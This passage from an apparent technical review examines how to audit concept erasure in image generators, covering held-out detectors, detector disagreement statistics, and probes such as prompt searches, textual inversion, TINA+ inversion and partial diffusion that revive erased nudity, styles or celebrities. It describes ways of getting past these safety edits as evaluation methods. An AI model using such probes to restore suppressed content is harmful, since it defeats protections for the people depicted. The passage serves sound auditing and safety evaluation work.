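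The theorem about class means doesn't extend to a generator's images. LEACE changes the same embedding that the classifier takes as input, whereas ESD and UCE change the generator's weights, and the detector is applied to the finished image. Like LEACE, UCE solves exactly for a linear change, but it applies that change to word embeddings, and many nonlinear steps separate those from the pixels. Even if UCE guarded the word embeddings perfectly against linear classifiers, a linear detector could still find the concept in the images.

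The test for failure is different too. In the text experiments, the edit fails if a new classifier can recover the author's race. For an image generator, a new classifier might be able to tell which images came from the prompt "a French horn" even if the model never drew a horn. In the EMMA benchmark, MACE replaces erased objects with sky, so a classifier could identify the erased prompts by detecting empty skies. An auditor should therefore train a new horn detector on images that people have labelled as containing horns, whatever the prompt. People can also check the detector's results by looking at the images, which they can't do with a text embedding.

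The closest parallel in image erasure is an edit that uses a detector's score as a reward. A fixed reward detector should be easier to evade than an adversary that keeps learning, yet in the available results, removal carries over to other detectors much better than it did with kernel erasure. When *FlowErase-RL* used one nudity detector as the reward, detections by NudeNet, a separate detector, also fell sharply, possibly because both detectors respond to many of the same visible features. The text experiments show that removal can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens with generated images.

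The results on embeddings apply more directly when an auditor examines a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. If a linear classifier cannot detect a concept in one layer, the concept may still be there in a nonlinear form, like the horns in the four-point case. The next layer could compute something like xy as a coordinate, and a linear classifier could then detect the concept there.

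## Scoring with detectors kept out of the edit

An auditor can't try every possible detector, but can at least score with a held-out one. This takes five steps:

1. List every model that the developers and auditors used. This includes the generator's text encoders, the detectors that selected or marked training images, those that supplied rewards or chose between versions of the edit, and those that guided the search.
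2. Choose at least one detector that isn't on the list and that differs from the listed ones in architecture, training data and task.
3. Save the edited model's images, score the same images with the held-out detector and the listed ones, and publish all the rates.
4. Have people label the images on which the detectors disagree, plus a random sample of those that no detector flagged.
5. If anyone changes the edit after seeing the held-out detector's results, add that detector to the list and find another for the final score.

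The second step requires three differences because one may not be enough. Zhu, for instance, checked for erased objects with ResNet-50 and then with a vision transformer. The architectures differ, but both networks were trained on ImageNet's labels, so both have to distinguish "cassette player" from "tape player". A difference in task can help more. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while some other detectors judge the whole image, and the two kinds are less likely to fail on the same picture.

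*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a safety scorer to steer a generator away from nudity. In its main experiments, the scorer is based on CLIP so that NudeNet isn't used both to guide the edit and to evaluate it.

### One detector inside the edit and another outside

In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used separate detectors to guide the edit and score the result for objects, but not for nudity. Their method subtracts the unwanted concept from the prompt's CLIP embedding without changing the model's weights, then generates an image and runs a detector on it. If the detector finds the concept, the method generates the image again with a stronger subtraction.

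| Test | Detector that triggers a second attempt | Detector that scores | Without second attempts | With second attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, plain prompts | AOD | OWL-ViT | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Objects, paraphrased prompts | AOD | OWL-ViT | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Nudity, 4,703 prompts | NudeNet | NudeNet | 47 detections | 1 detection |

The fall from 47 to 1 is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most impressive. The method makes a second attempt at an image only if NudeNet finds nudity in the first, so any nudity that NudeNet misses remains. If NudeNet's recall were 80%, it would have missed about 12 more cases among the first attempts. Those 12 would still be there after the second attempts, and the final count would still be 1.

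The object results don't have this problem, because OWL-ViT could have found objects that AOD had missed. But using AOD did some harm, because it sometimes mistook a truck for a car and triggered needless second attempts. The rate at which OWL-ViT recognised objects the model was supposed to keep fell from 87.4% to 85.6%. OWL-ViT isn't fully independent of the method, though, because it starts from CLIP-type image and text encoders and the method changes CLIP text embeddings.

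A detector inside the edit doesn't always give a flattering score. Besides the held-out Open-NSFW2 scores for their NudeNet-guided edits, Komaei Koma and colleagues published NudeNet's own results, labelled as a same-classifier diagnostic. Both sets of counts are out of 4,000 images:

| Detector | ESD | ESD with NudeNet guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 212 | 93 | 56% |
| Open-NSFW2 | 510 | 201 | 61% |

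NudeNet shows a slightly smaller improvement than the other detector. If the edit mainly worked by avoiding detection by NudeNet, NudeNet should show the larger improvement, so this is good evidence that the guidance removed nudity in general. But the two detectors give different estimates of how much remains, with one flagging 2.3% of images and the other 5.0%.

### How hard the edited model must be pushed

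In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu separated the detectors differently, using one pair to guide a search inside each edited model and others to count how often the concept came back in ordinary use.

The search leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. At each denoising step it adds a small push to the model's noise estimate, and it looks for the smallest total push that produces an image of the concept. Zhu calls this total the barrier:

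ΔS = minimum over u of [ ½ Σ ‖u_t‖² Δt + λ · max(0, τ − h(x)) ]

Here u_t is the push at step t, Δt is the length of the step, x is the finished image and h(x) is its detector score. The last term penalizes a detector score below the required τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An unedited model draws the concept without help, so its barrier is about zero.

A search that relies on one detector may find an image that triggers the detector without showing the concept. Zhu therefore required two detectors, CLIP and DINOv2, to confirm the result. DINOv2 is an image network trained without text. For nudity, the DINOv2 check compared the image with the average embeddings of nude figures and of clothed people. The score h(x) is the lower of the two detectors' rescaled scores, so a high score from one can't make up for a low score from the other.

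To measure ordinary use, Zhu generated 1,500 images with each edited model, using plain prompts such as "a naked woman". Zhu then counted nudity with NudeNet and objects with ResNet-50, neither of which was used in the search.

Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the Spearman correlation between barrier and flag rate was −0.76. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the cases, and −1 would mean that a higher barrier always went with a lower flag rate. The search and the count used different detectors, so one detector's quirks can't have produced the correlation by affecting both numbers.

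In all 18 pairs where Zhu compared two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier had the lower flag rate. Eleven of those pairs included SLD, which is easy to rank because it barely suppresses the concept under plain prompts. The other seven pairs are a harder test, but the sample is small. A much simpler measure, how far the edit moved the cross-attention weights, also ranked 18 of 19 pairs correctly.

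For nudity, the barriers and flag rates were:

| Method | Barrier | Images flagged by NudeNet | Barrier that would match the flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | near 0 | 85.5% | 0.2 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The last column follows from the theory behind the measure, in which a perfect search would give a barrier of −ln P, where P is the probability that the model generates the concept unaided. A barrier of 75.5 would then mean a probability of about 1 in 10³³, yet NudeNet flagged nearly one in ten ESD images. The estimates are far too high, partly because the search stops before it finds the smallest push. A longer search cut the barrier for one church edit from 240 to 146. Zhu therefore relies only on the order of the barriers, so a high barrier can't certify that a concept is rare.

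Requiring two detectors to agree also narrows what counts as the concept. If the model draws the concept in a form that either CLIP or DINOv2 fails to recognise, the search continues and the barrier rises. The search satisfied both detectors for all eight UCE models but only two of five ESD models. For the other three, the recorded barrier comes from a failed search.

### The same images under other detectors

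Zhu then scored the same nudity images with a second detector, a vision transformer from the developer Falconsai that classifies the whole image instead of looking for body parts.

| Model | NudeNet | Falconsai classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 44.3% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but their rates differ. The original model's rate halves while UCE's rises, so no single correction factor could convert one column into the other. If a certificate allowed a flag rate of up to 5%, ESD would fail with NudeNet but pass with the Falconsai classifier.

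A third detector, which used CLIP to choose between descriptions, flagged 29% to 99% of images, while NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%. It still ranked RECE best, followed by ESD, UCE and the original model. CLIP was also part of the search for the barrier, so this detector was less independent than the other two.

The detectors also disagreed about which images to flag. Zhu measured this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. Two detectors that each flag a random 2% of images will agree on 96% of them, simply because both leave most images unflagged. Kappa is

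κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which the detectors agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each one flags. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Zhu's detectors reached at most 0.21.

Suppose NudeNet and the Falconsai classifier had a kappa of 0.21 on the 1,500 UCE images. NudeNet flagged 246 of them (16.4%) and the Falconsai classifier flagged 303 (20.2%), so they would agree on 70% of the images by chance. A kappa of 0.21 would mean they agreed on about 76%. Despite their similar rates, both detectors would then have flagged only about 97 of the roughly 452 images flagged by at least one.

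Kappa is also low whenever two detectors flag very different shares of images. If one flags 29% and the other 0.8%, kappa can't exceed 0.04, even if the first flags every image that the second does. A low kappa may therefore mean that one detector has a much looser definition of nudity, rather than that either makes random mistakes.

A developer who only wants to choose between UCE and RECE can use the ranking, which stayed the same under both changes of detector. Certifying absence requires the rate, because it measures how much of the concept remains, and here the rate depends heavily on the detector. The detector also affects comparisons between published tables. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows the conventions of each benchmark it uses, so NudeNet's version, labels and threshold change from one test to another. Every method within a table gets the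 same settings, so the rankings are fair, but rates can't be compared between tables.

Even the ranking can change with the detector when two methods score similarly. On 931 less explicit prompts, NudeNet flagged about 13 images from RECE and 18 from ESD, while the Falconsai classifier flagged about 40 from RECE and 36 from ESD. Differences of four or five images could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for stable rankings is also weak. For nudity, Zhu compared three edits, SLD and the original model, and the confidence intervals for SLD and the original model overlap. Three edits would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The object results cover more cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between ResNet-50 and the vision transformer over 15 combinations, but those two detectors were trained on the same labels. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so none of the rates is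 known to be right.

Zhu also used the audit to repair the UCE model. Zhu collected images that NudeNet had flagged, worked out which embeddings produced them, and removed those embeddings with another UCE edit. Finding the images, tuning the repair and testing it each used a separate set of random starting noise, which guards against a lucky result but not against nudity that NudeNet misses. After the repair, NudeNet flagged none of 1,500 test images, down from 16.2%. The Falconsai classifier, which was held out of the repair, flagged two (0.13%), down from 21.8%. The held-out detector therefore changed the result only slightly, and the repair's effect extended well beyond what NudeNet detects. Someone would have to look at the two remaining images to tell whether they are false alarms.

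### When the ranking changes as well

Kil and colleagues found larger disagreements when they rescored their nudity images with NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.8. Their main detector was Qwen3-VL, the model judge that applied their four-label rubric. The table gives the results for 151 prompts that other researchers had optimised to get past safeguards. SAFREE removes unsafe content from the prompt's embedding, Safe Denoiser and SGF are additions to it, and EBSG is the method Kil and colleagues propose.

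| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Judged FULL | Judged NOTRELEVANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% |
| SAFREE | 29.1% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 35.1% | 24.5% | 4.6% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% |
| EBSG | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Of the five safeguards, SAFREE with SGF has the lowest rate under NudeNet and the highest under the judge. NudeNet flagged 9 of the combination's 151 images, while the judge labelled 39 as full nudity, so they disagree on at least 30. The combination ranked first under NudeNet on all four sets of nudity prompts, but never under the judge.

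Circularity may be part of the reason. Kil and colleagues describe both additions to SAFREE as "NudeNet-routed", so NudeNet isn't held out for either. But Safe Denoiser scored worse under NudeNet than plain SAFREE on all four sets, so using NudeNet doesn't guarantee a good NudeNet score. The judge may not be fully held out either. Kil and colleagues tuned EBSG's settings for each concept, and if they used the judge's verdicts for that tuning, EBSG had an advantage when the judge scored it.

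For six other kinds of content they rescored the images with Q16, the CLIP-based detector of offensive images. The results for self-harm, with 60 images per method, contain two different sorts of disagreement:

| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Judged FULL | Judged SAFE or PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| SAFREE | 21.7% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| EBSG | 55.0% | 28.3% | 58.3% |

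Q16 and the judge give conflicting results for SAFREE and EBSG. For SLD, both indicate that little self-harm remains, and the poor figure in the last column comes from the scoring rule. The judge labelled 86.7% of SLD's images NOTRELEVANT, and the paper's main score doesn't count those as successes. Some of these images may be ruined, but others may be ordinary pictures with no hint of self-harm, which the written instructions also class as NOTRELEVANT. An auditor certifying absence should accept the ordinary pictures, and so would have to separate them from the ruined ones.

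Kil and colleagues also compared the judge with twenty volunteers, who labelled 400 images from the original model, SAFREE and EBSG, covering eight kinds of content. For the 328 images with at least three votes, the judge chose the majority label 62.2% of the time, ranging from 45.0% for harassment to 83.7% for sexual content. When SAFE and PARTIAL counted as one label, agreement rose to 82.6% overall and 93.0% for sexual content.

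The judge found 32 of the 34 images that people labelled FULL, a recall of 94%. But it also gave that label to 53 of the 294 other images, so its specificity was 82%. If that specificity held for a model that never drew a full violation, the judge would still label about 18% of the model's images FULL.

This makes the judge a cautious detector overall, and apparently a more accurate one for nudity, where it disagreed with people about only three of 43 images after labels were merged. So it is unlikely that most of the 30 disputed SGF images are false alarms by the judge. However, the volunteers saw no SGF images, and Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in rankings doesn't show which detector is right about a particular image. Labelling the disputed images would show which detector is right about each one.

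### How much a second detector adds

An auditor with two held-out detectors might count the concept as present if either one flags it. An image then escapes only if both miss it. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same images. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of concept-containing images that each detector misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √[m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)]

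If two detectors each miss 20% of cases, they both miss 0.04 + 0.16ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what two independent detectors would miss together, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The joint miss rate is 4% if the errors are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if the detectors always fail together, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

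Adding detectors doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same cases. Suppose one horn in nine takes a form that no available detector recognises, and each detector independently misses 10% of the rest. Each detector then misses 20% of all horns, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of detectors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
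|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 11.1% |

With the blind spot, the third and fourth detectors find almost nothing new, but they add false alarms. If each detector has a specificity of 99% and their false alarms are independent, the four together flag about 4% of images that contain no horn.

The opposite rule, which counts the concept as present only if both detectors flag it, reduces false alarms but misses more. If two independent detectors each miss 20% of cases, this rule misses 36%. It is reasonable for confirming that a search has brought a concept back, as Zhu did with CLIP and DINOv2, but poor for certifying that nothing remains.

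A low kappa doesn't show that two detectors make independent misses. Kappa covers all images, including those without the concept, so two detectors can disagree often about bare shoulders and swimwear while both missing the same painted nudes. To estimate ρ, people have to label images that contain the concept and record which detectors missed each one. For 100 horns and an error correlation of 0.5, the counts would be:

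| | Second detector finds it | Second detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First detector finds it | 72 | 8 |
| First detector misses it | 8 | 12 |

If people labelled only the images on which the detectors disagree, they would find 16 horns and could conclude that each detector catches the horns the other misses. The 12 horns that both missed would turn up only in a random sample of images that neither detector flagged.

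## Choosing inputs that could bring the concept back

A detector can judge only the images an audit generates, so even a perfect one finds nothing if the audit never uses an input that brings the concept out. Inputs differ in how much access they need. Anyone can type the concept's name or a description of it, but optimising an artificial word embedding or starting from a half-finished picture requires a copy of the model. Prompts may be enough if people can use the model only through a website, but the audit should include the other two kinds of input if anyone can download the weights.

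### Names and descriptions

For EMMA, Wei and colleagues tried to bring back 79 everyday objects. Some prompts named the object, some used a synonym ("kitten" for "cat"), and others used short or long descriptions that ChatGPT had written without the name. Subtracting the benchmark's erasure scores from 100% gives these flag rates:

| Model | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
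|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE looks almost perfect and UCE much worse when the prompt names the object, but UCE is slightly ahead with long descriptions. The detector was less accurate on edited models, so a three-point gap means little, but detector errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 1.4% to 29.5%.

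The original model's results show whether a prompt is a useful test. MACE had a flag rate of only 6.9% with long descriptions of art styles, but the original model's rate was only 10.9%, so the edited model still produced the style nearly two thirds as often. Long descriptions of celebrities were even less useful, because the original model drew the right person just 7.5% of the time. The descriptions were mostly clear to people, since four people picked the right celebrity from five options 93% of the time, and the right art style 80% of the time. An auditor should therefore run every input on the original model too, and give little weight to those that seldom produce the concept there.

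### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

When asked for a dog, a model edited to forget dogs usually draws something coherent that isn't a dog. Lu and colleagues point out that a generator also draws something coherent when the prompt is random letters, so the substitute image doesn't show whether the model can still draw dogs. They propose two explanations of what an edit might have done.

Guidance-based avoidance changes where the prompt steers the model but leaves its ability to draw the concept intact. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept however it is steered, so it draws something similar instead. Avoidance should therefore fail when an input steers the model to the concept another way, while removal should hold up better but do more damage to related concepts.

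Lu and colleagues compared the accounts using several probes, including textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for text that revives the concept. In a third probe, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. A fourth added extra random noise after each step. The table gives the share of resulting images that a classifier assigned to the erased concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

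| Method | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
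| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The results for UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, and those for gradient ascent fit the removal account. RECE and STEREO show why one probe isn't enough. RECE does almost as well as gradient ascent against UnlearnDiffAtk but fails badly against textual inversion. STEREO resists every probe except the one that starts from an image the original model has already denoised for 10 steps.

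Lu and colleagues also examined the images each model generated as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one substitute, while the two ESD versions produced many different things. This matches the two accounts, although an edit that merely avoids a concept could also converge on a single substitute.

### Noise and missing pieces

The result for extra noise depends partly on how the test counts images. The probe makes 24 images for each prompt, uses CLIP to choose the one closest to the concept, and passes only that one to the classifier. A small chance of the concept appearing in each image can therefore produce a high rate per prompt. A form of the concept that CLIP doesn't recognise would probably not reach the classifier.

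A smaller change, switching the sampler, produced a more worrying result. Lu and colleagues found that the standard sampler in these tests, which adds no fresh noise, produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With DDPM, an ordinary sampler that adds some noise at each step, the rate was 13.0% for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. Unless choosing the best of several images also raised those rates, changing a routine setting was enough to undo part of the edit. A certificate should therefore name the samplers it covers.

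They also tried inpainting, in which the model fills a blank square in a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of pictures completed by the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those completed by the edited models. Even with gradient ascent, the rate was 61.7%. But the square covered only about 19% of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it may have recognised the concept from the part the model hadn't drawn. Running the classifier on the pictures before the model fills the square would show how much of the rate comes from the surroundings.

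CLIP similarity, which Lu and colleagues measured only inside the square, is more informative. It fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so the edits affected what the models filled in. The flag rate can't be calculated from these averages.

### Running a picture backwards

The text-free probe in the VisualErase results is *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a real image of the erased concept and works backwards through the denoising steps to find starting noise that leads to that image. It then runs the edited model forwards from that noise with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks whether the concept appears.

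Working backwards is difficult because each step depends on a noise estimate for a state that the probe hasn't found yet. If z_t is the state at step t, the exact relation is

z_t = A_t · z_(t−1) + B_t · ε(z_t)

where the sampler fixes the numbers A_t and B_t. Ordinary inversion replaces ε(z_t) with the estimate for the previous state. Those small errors add up, especially without a prompt to guide the model. TINA, the first version of the probe, adjusts z_t until both sides agree.

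Xiang and colleagues used TINA+ alongside six text-based attacks when they evaluated VisualErase. Five attacks search for prompts, and the sixth, CCE, learns a new word embedding. These are the rates at which the style classifier ranked Van Gogh first:

| Model | Named in prompt | Highest of five prompt searches | Learned embedding | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
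| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, holds up well unless the attacker can supply an embedding. The contrast is even larger for STEREO when the erased concept is Taylor Swift's identity. STEREO scored 0% on ordinary prompts and on all six text-based attacks, which a text-only audit would have counted as a perfect result, but 94% under TINA+.

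A probe that needs less access to the model sometimes recovers a concept that a more invasive probe misses. One version of VisualErase changes only the self-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to one another. On that version, TINA+, the more invasive probe, recovered Van Gogh's style in none of 50 cases, but a prompt search recovered it in three.

### Handing over a half-finished picture

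In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) introduced partial diffusion, the test in which the original model starts a picture and the edited one finishes it. Both models receive the same prompt, and the auditor varies the share of steps the original model runs. When the original ran the first 25% of the steps, an ESD-x model that should have forgotten Van Gogh produced his style again for the prompt *Starry Night*.

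Two scores summarise the outcome. The Concept Confidence Score (CCS) is the confidence that the finished picture belongs to the erased concept. The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares the edited model's internal representations with those of the fully trained model to measure how much of the concept has come back. Based on these descriptions, lower scores indicate more complete erasure.

Deng and colleagues use the same two scores to evaluate AVCE, but their account of CRS contradicts itself. They define it as the CLIP similarity between the finished picture and a reference image of the concept, which should fall as the concept disappears. Yet they state that a higher CRS means better removal. Their results for objects in SDXL help to show which is right:

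| Method | CRS | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| STEREO | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| AVCE | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If CRS measured similarity to the concept, ESD's pictures would look very unlike the objects even though a classifier was 85% confident that they showed them, and the reverse would be true for AVCE. The figures are consistent only if the published CRS rises as the concept disappears, perhaps because it is 1 minus the similarity. Higher is therefore probably better in this table, as claimed, and the written definition is probably wrong. CCS is the safer score until someone checks the code.

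Deng and colleagues also changed the test by adding noise to a finished reference image and giving the edited model an empty prompt. They report averages over six guidance scales, but the scale normally has no effect with an empty prompt, so the six runs probably repeat one result. Their setting of 0.6 leaves 60% of the steps to the edited model, whereas in Sharma and colleagues' test it would give that share to the original model. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

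Both scores still depend on a detector. In the AVCE version, CRS uses CLIP and CCS uses a classifier. Even when a better input draws out a hidden concept, the final detector may still miss it. Circularity also remains a problem. VisualErase's 6% for Taylor Swift under TINA+ was measured with the same celebrity detector that helped to build its training data. An auditor can reduce this by using separate detectors for the search and the count, as Zhu did.

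### Training against the audit

AVCE uses the audit's approach during the edit itself. It first searches for embeddings that could revive the concept, then rewrites the attention layers to weaken the model's response to them. It then temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights while training the self-attention layers to respond to the concept's name as they would to an empty prompt. Deng and colleagues use partial diffusion as their main evaluation.

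This is reasonable engineering, and it is less circular than training on the final score, because the training compares noise estimates and uses neither CRS nor CCS. But AVCE's good audit scores are weaker evidence of forgetting than the same scores would be for a method designed without the audit in mind, because the edit may have blocked one way of recovering the concept while leaving others open. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because they weren't designed for this test.

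Three prompt attacks that AVCE's training didn't use provide better evidence. For SDXL objects, they succeeded 14.5% to 17.2% of the time against AVCE, compared with 68.2% to 80.4% against STEREO. The attacks partly overlap with the edit, since AVCE also searches for dangerous embeddings, but ResNet-50 scored the images. The results support a large improvement over STEREO, though the attacks still brought the objects back about one time in six.

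The main SDXL comparison can't show that the other methods hid their concepts, though Deng and colleagues read it that way. Excluding the two models that collapsed, ResNet-50 still recognised the supposedly erased objects in 64% to 78% of images when the prompt simply named them, so those edits had failed the easiest test. A model shows concealment only if it passes the prompt tests and then fails the audit, as STEREO does with Taylor Swift.

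VisualErase raises a milder version of the same concern, because its training includes noisy images of the concept with an empty prompt, much like the conditions TINA+ uses. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when that part of the training was left out, and in 2% when it was the only part used. Xiang and colleagues used no TINA+ outputs in training, but a different text-free probe would still be a better test of whether the concept has gone. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AVCE and didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the concept.

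### When the probe supplies the concept

The main objection to these probes is that a strong one may bring the concept with it. A name contains very little information about what a French horn looks like. An embedding that Lu and colleagues optimise on 100 images can contain much more, and researchers originally developed textual inversion to teach generators about new things, such as a user's own toy. TINA+ starts with a complete picture. (A question to a language model can give away its answer in a similar way.)

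Inversion can make even a useless network seem to remember every image it is given. Suppose the network always estimates the noise as zero. The probe, working backwards, would only scale down the picture's values a little at each step. The sampler would then scale them back up by the same amounts and return the picture exactly.

Xiang and colleagues found a real case close to this. Inversion produced recognisable images of the target even with a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing. To rule out such cases, TINA+ checks the size of each intermediate state. If z_0 is the compressed picture, D is how many numbers it contains, and a_t is the fraction of the picture's squared size that should remain at step t, then the expected squared size is

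a_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − a_t) · D

By the last backward step, a_t is almost zero, so the state should be almost entirely noise, with a squared size near D. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, D is 16,384 and the standard deviation of the squared size is about 181. The useless network would end with a shrunken picture whose squared size was close to zero, about 90 standard deviations too small. The random network's states also became far too small. TINA+ penalises states that are too small, and it starts from a partly noised picture because the earliest backward steps are unstable.

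This check excludes one kind of false recovery, but a state of the right size could still contain a copied picture. A random network is also too weak a control, because it can't draw anything. An edited model can still draw metal, curves and hands, and may be able to reconstruct a horn from those even if it has forgotten horns. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, including pictures of things that were never in the training data.

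The nudity results add to the doubt. TINA+ succeeded 42.4% of the time on the original model and 47.5% on one edited with SalUn, which had scored 0% on all the text-based tests. SalUn had also damaged the model's ordinary images, raising FID from 14.0 to 31.1. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the edit left the relevant knowledge untouched while harming much else, or the probe supplied much of what the detector found.

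The auditor therefore needs to run the same probe, with the same settings and detector, on a working model that never had the concept. These invented results show why:

| Model | Probe finds real knowledge | Probe supplies most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Edited | 60% | 60% |
| Never had the concept | 10% | 55% |

The edited model's 60% is strong evidence of remaining knowledge in the first case and weak evidence in the second. If n is the rate for the model that never had the concept, o the rate for the original and e the rate for the edited model, the auditor can compare them with

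(e − n) / (o − n)

This gives 63% in the first case and 14% in the second. The percentage measures how much of the probe's success depends on having learned the concept, not how much knowledge remains. If o and n are nearly equal, the probe can't distinguish models that know the concept from those that don't, and the auditor should drop it.

Training a large generator without French horns is expensive. A cheaper check is to build an object the original model can't have seen, such as an unusual brass instrument, photograph it, and run the probe on those pictures. If inversion reproduces the new instrument as often as the erased horn, recovering the horn is weak evidence of what the model retains. The new object should be about as complex as a horn, and the auditor would need a detector that can recognise it.

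In the partial diffusion tests by Lu and colleagues, all seven edited models received pictures that the original model had started. Gradient ascent scored 3.2% after 10 steps, which serves as a limited control. It shows that the unfinished pictures don't force the concept to appear, although a model with less general damage might score higher.

Another approach is to train the model further without showing it the concept. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) reports that erased concepts return after further training, even with general or unrelated prompts. If someone has checked that the new training images don't contain the concept, its return is strong evidence that the edited model had kept it. This test matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users who fine-tune them for another purpose could bring the concept back by accident.

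## Comparing the edited model with one that never learned the material

An auditor can use a working model that never learned the concept to check a probe, and can also compare it with the edited model to test whether anyone can tell the two apart. If nobody can, the edited model has forgotten the concept in the sense of equivalence. This comparison requires a list of the material to forget and a reference model trained without that material, but it doesn't require a definition of the concept or a detector for it.

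### Forget quality

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed for the reference model by inventing the material. They used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned an existing language model on all of them. For the reference, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of that model on the same data, leaving out the 2, 10 or 20 authors that the edited model should forget.

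Their measure starts with a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in that answer. For example, if the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. Maini and colleagues paraphrase the right answer because the original model may favour the exact wording it learned. A ratio well below 1 means the model still favours the right answer.

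Maini and colleagues compare the edited model's ratios with the reference model's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value of R, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios at or below R, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call this p-value forget quality, and a high value counts as good forgetting.

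The test comparing the original Llama-2-7B with a reference version trained without 20 of the authors gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so it separates the two easily. When the same model had to forget two authors, none of the four unlearning methods produced a p-value above 0.01. When it had to forget more, some edited models reached high p-values, but they had become unusable.

A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions misses many differences. Suppose the largest gap is 0.2. With 40 questions (two authors), the p-value is about 0.4, which looks like good forgetting. With 400 questions (20 authors), the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. *TULIP* (2026) still uses this measure, including on a task with only 20 questions about a sales contract, where the gap must reach 0.45 before the p-value falls below 0.05.

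*SALMUBench* (2026), which tests the unlearning of sensitive associations between images and text, treats a non-significant difference from a "Clean" model as the ideal result. A small sample can produce this result even when the models differ. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and passing the model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below it. A small sample then makes the test harder to pass because it widens the interval.

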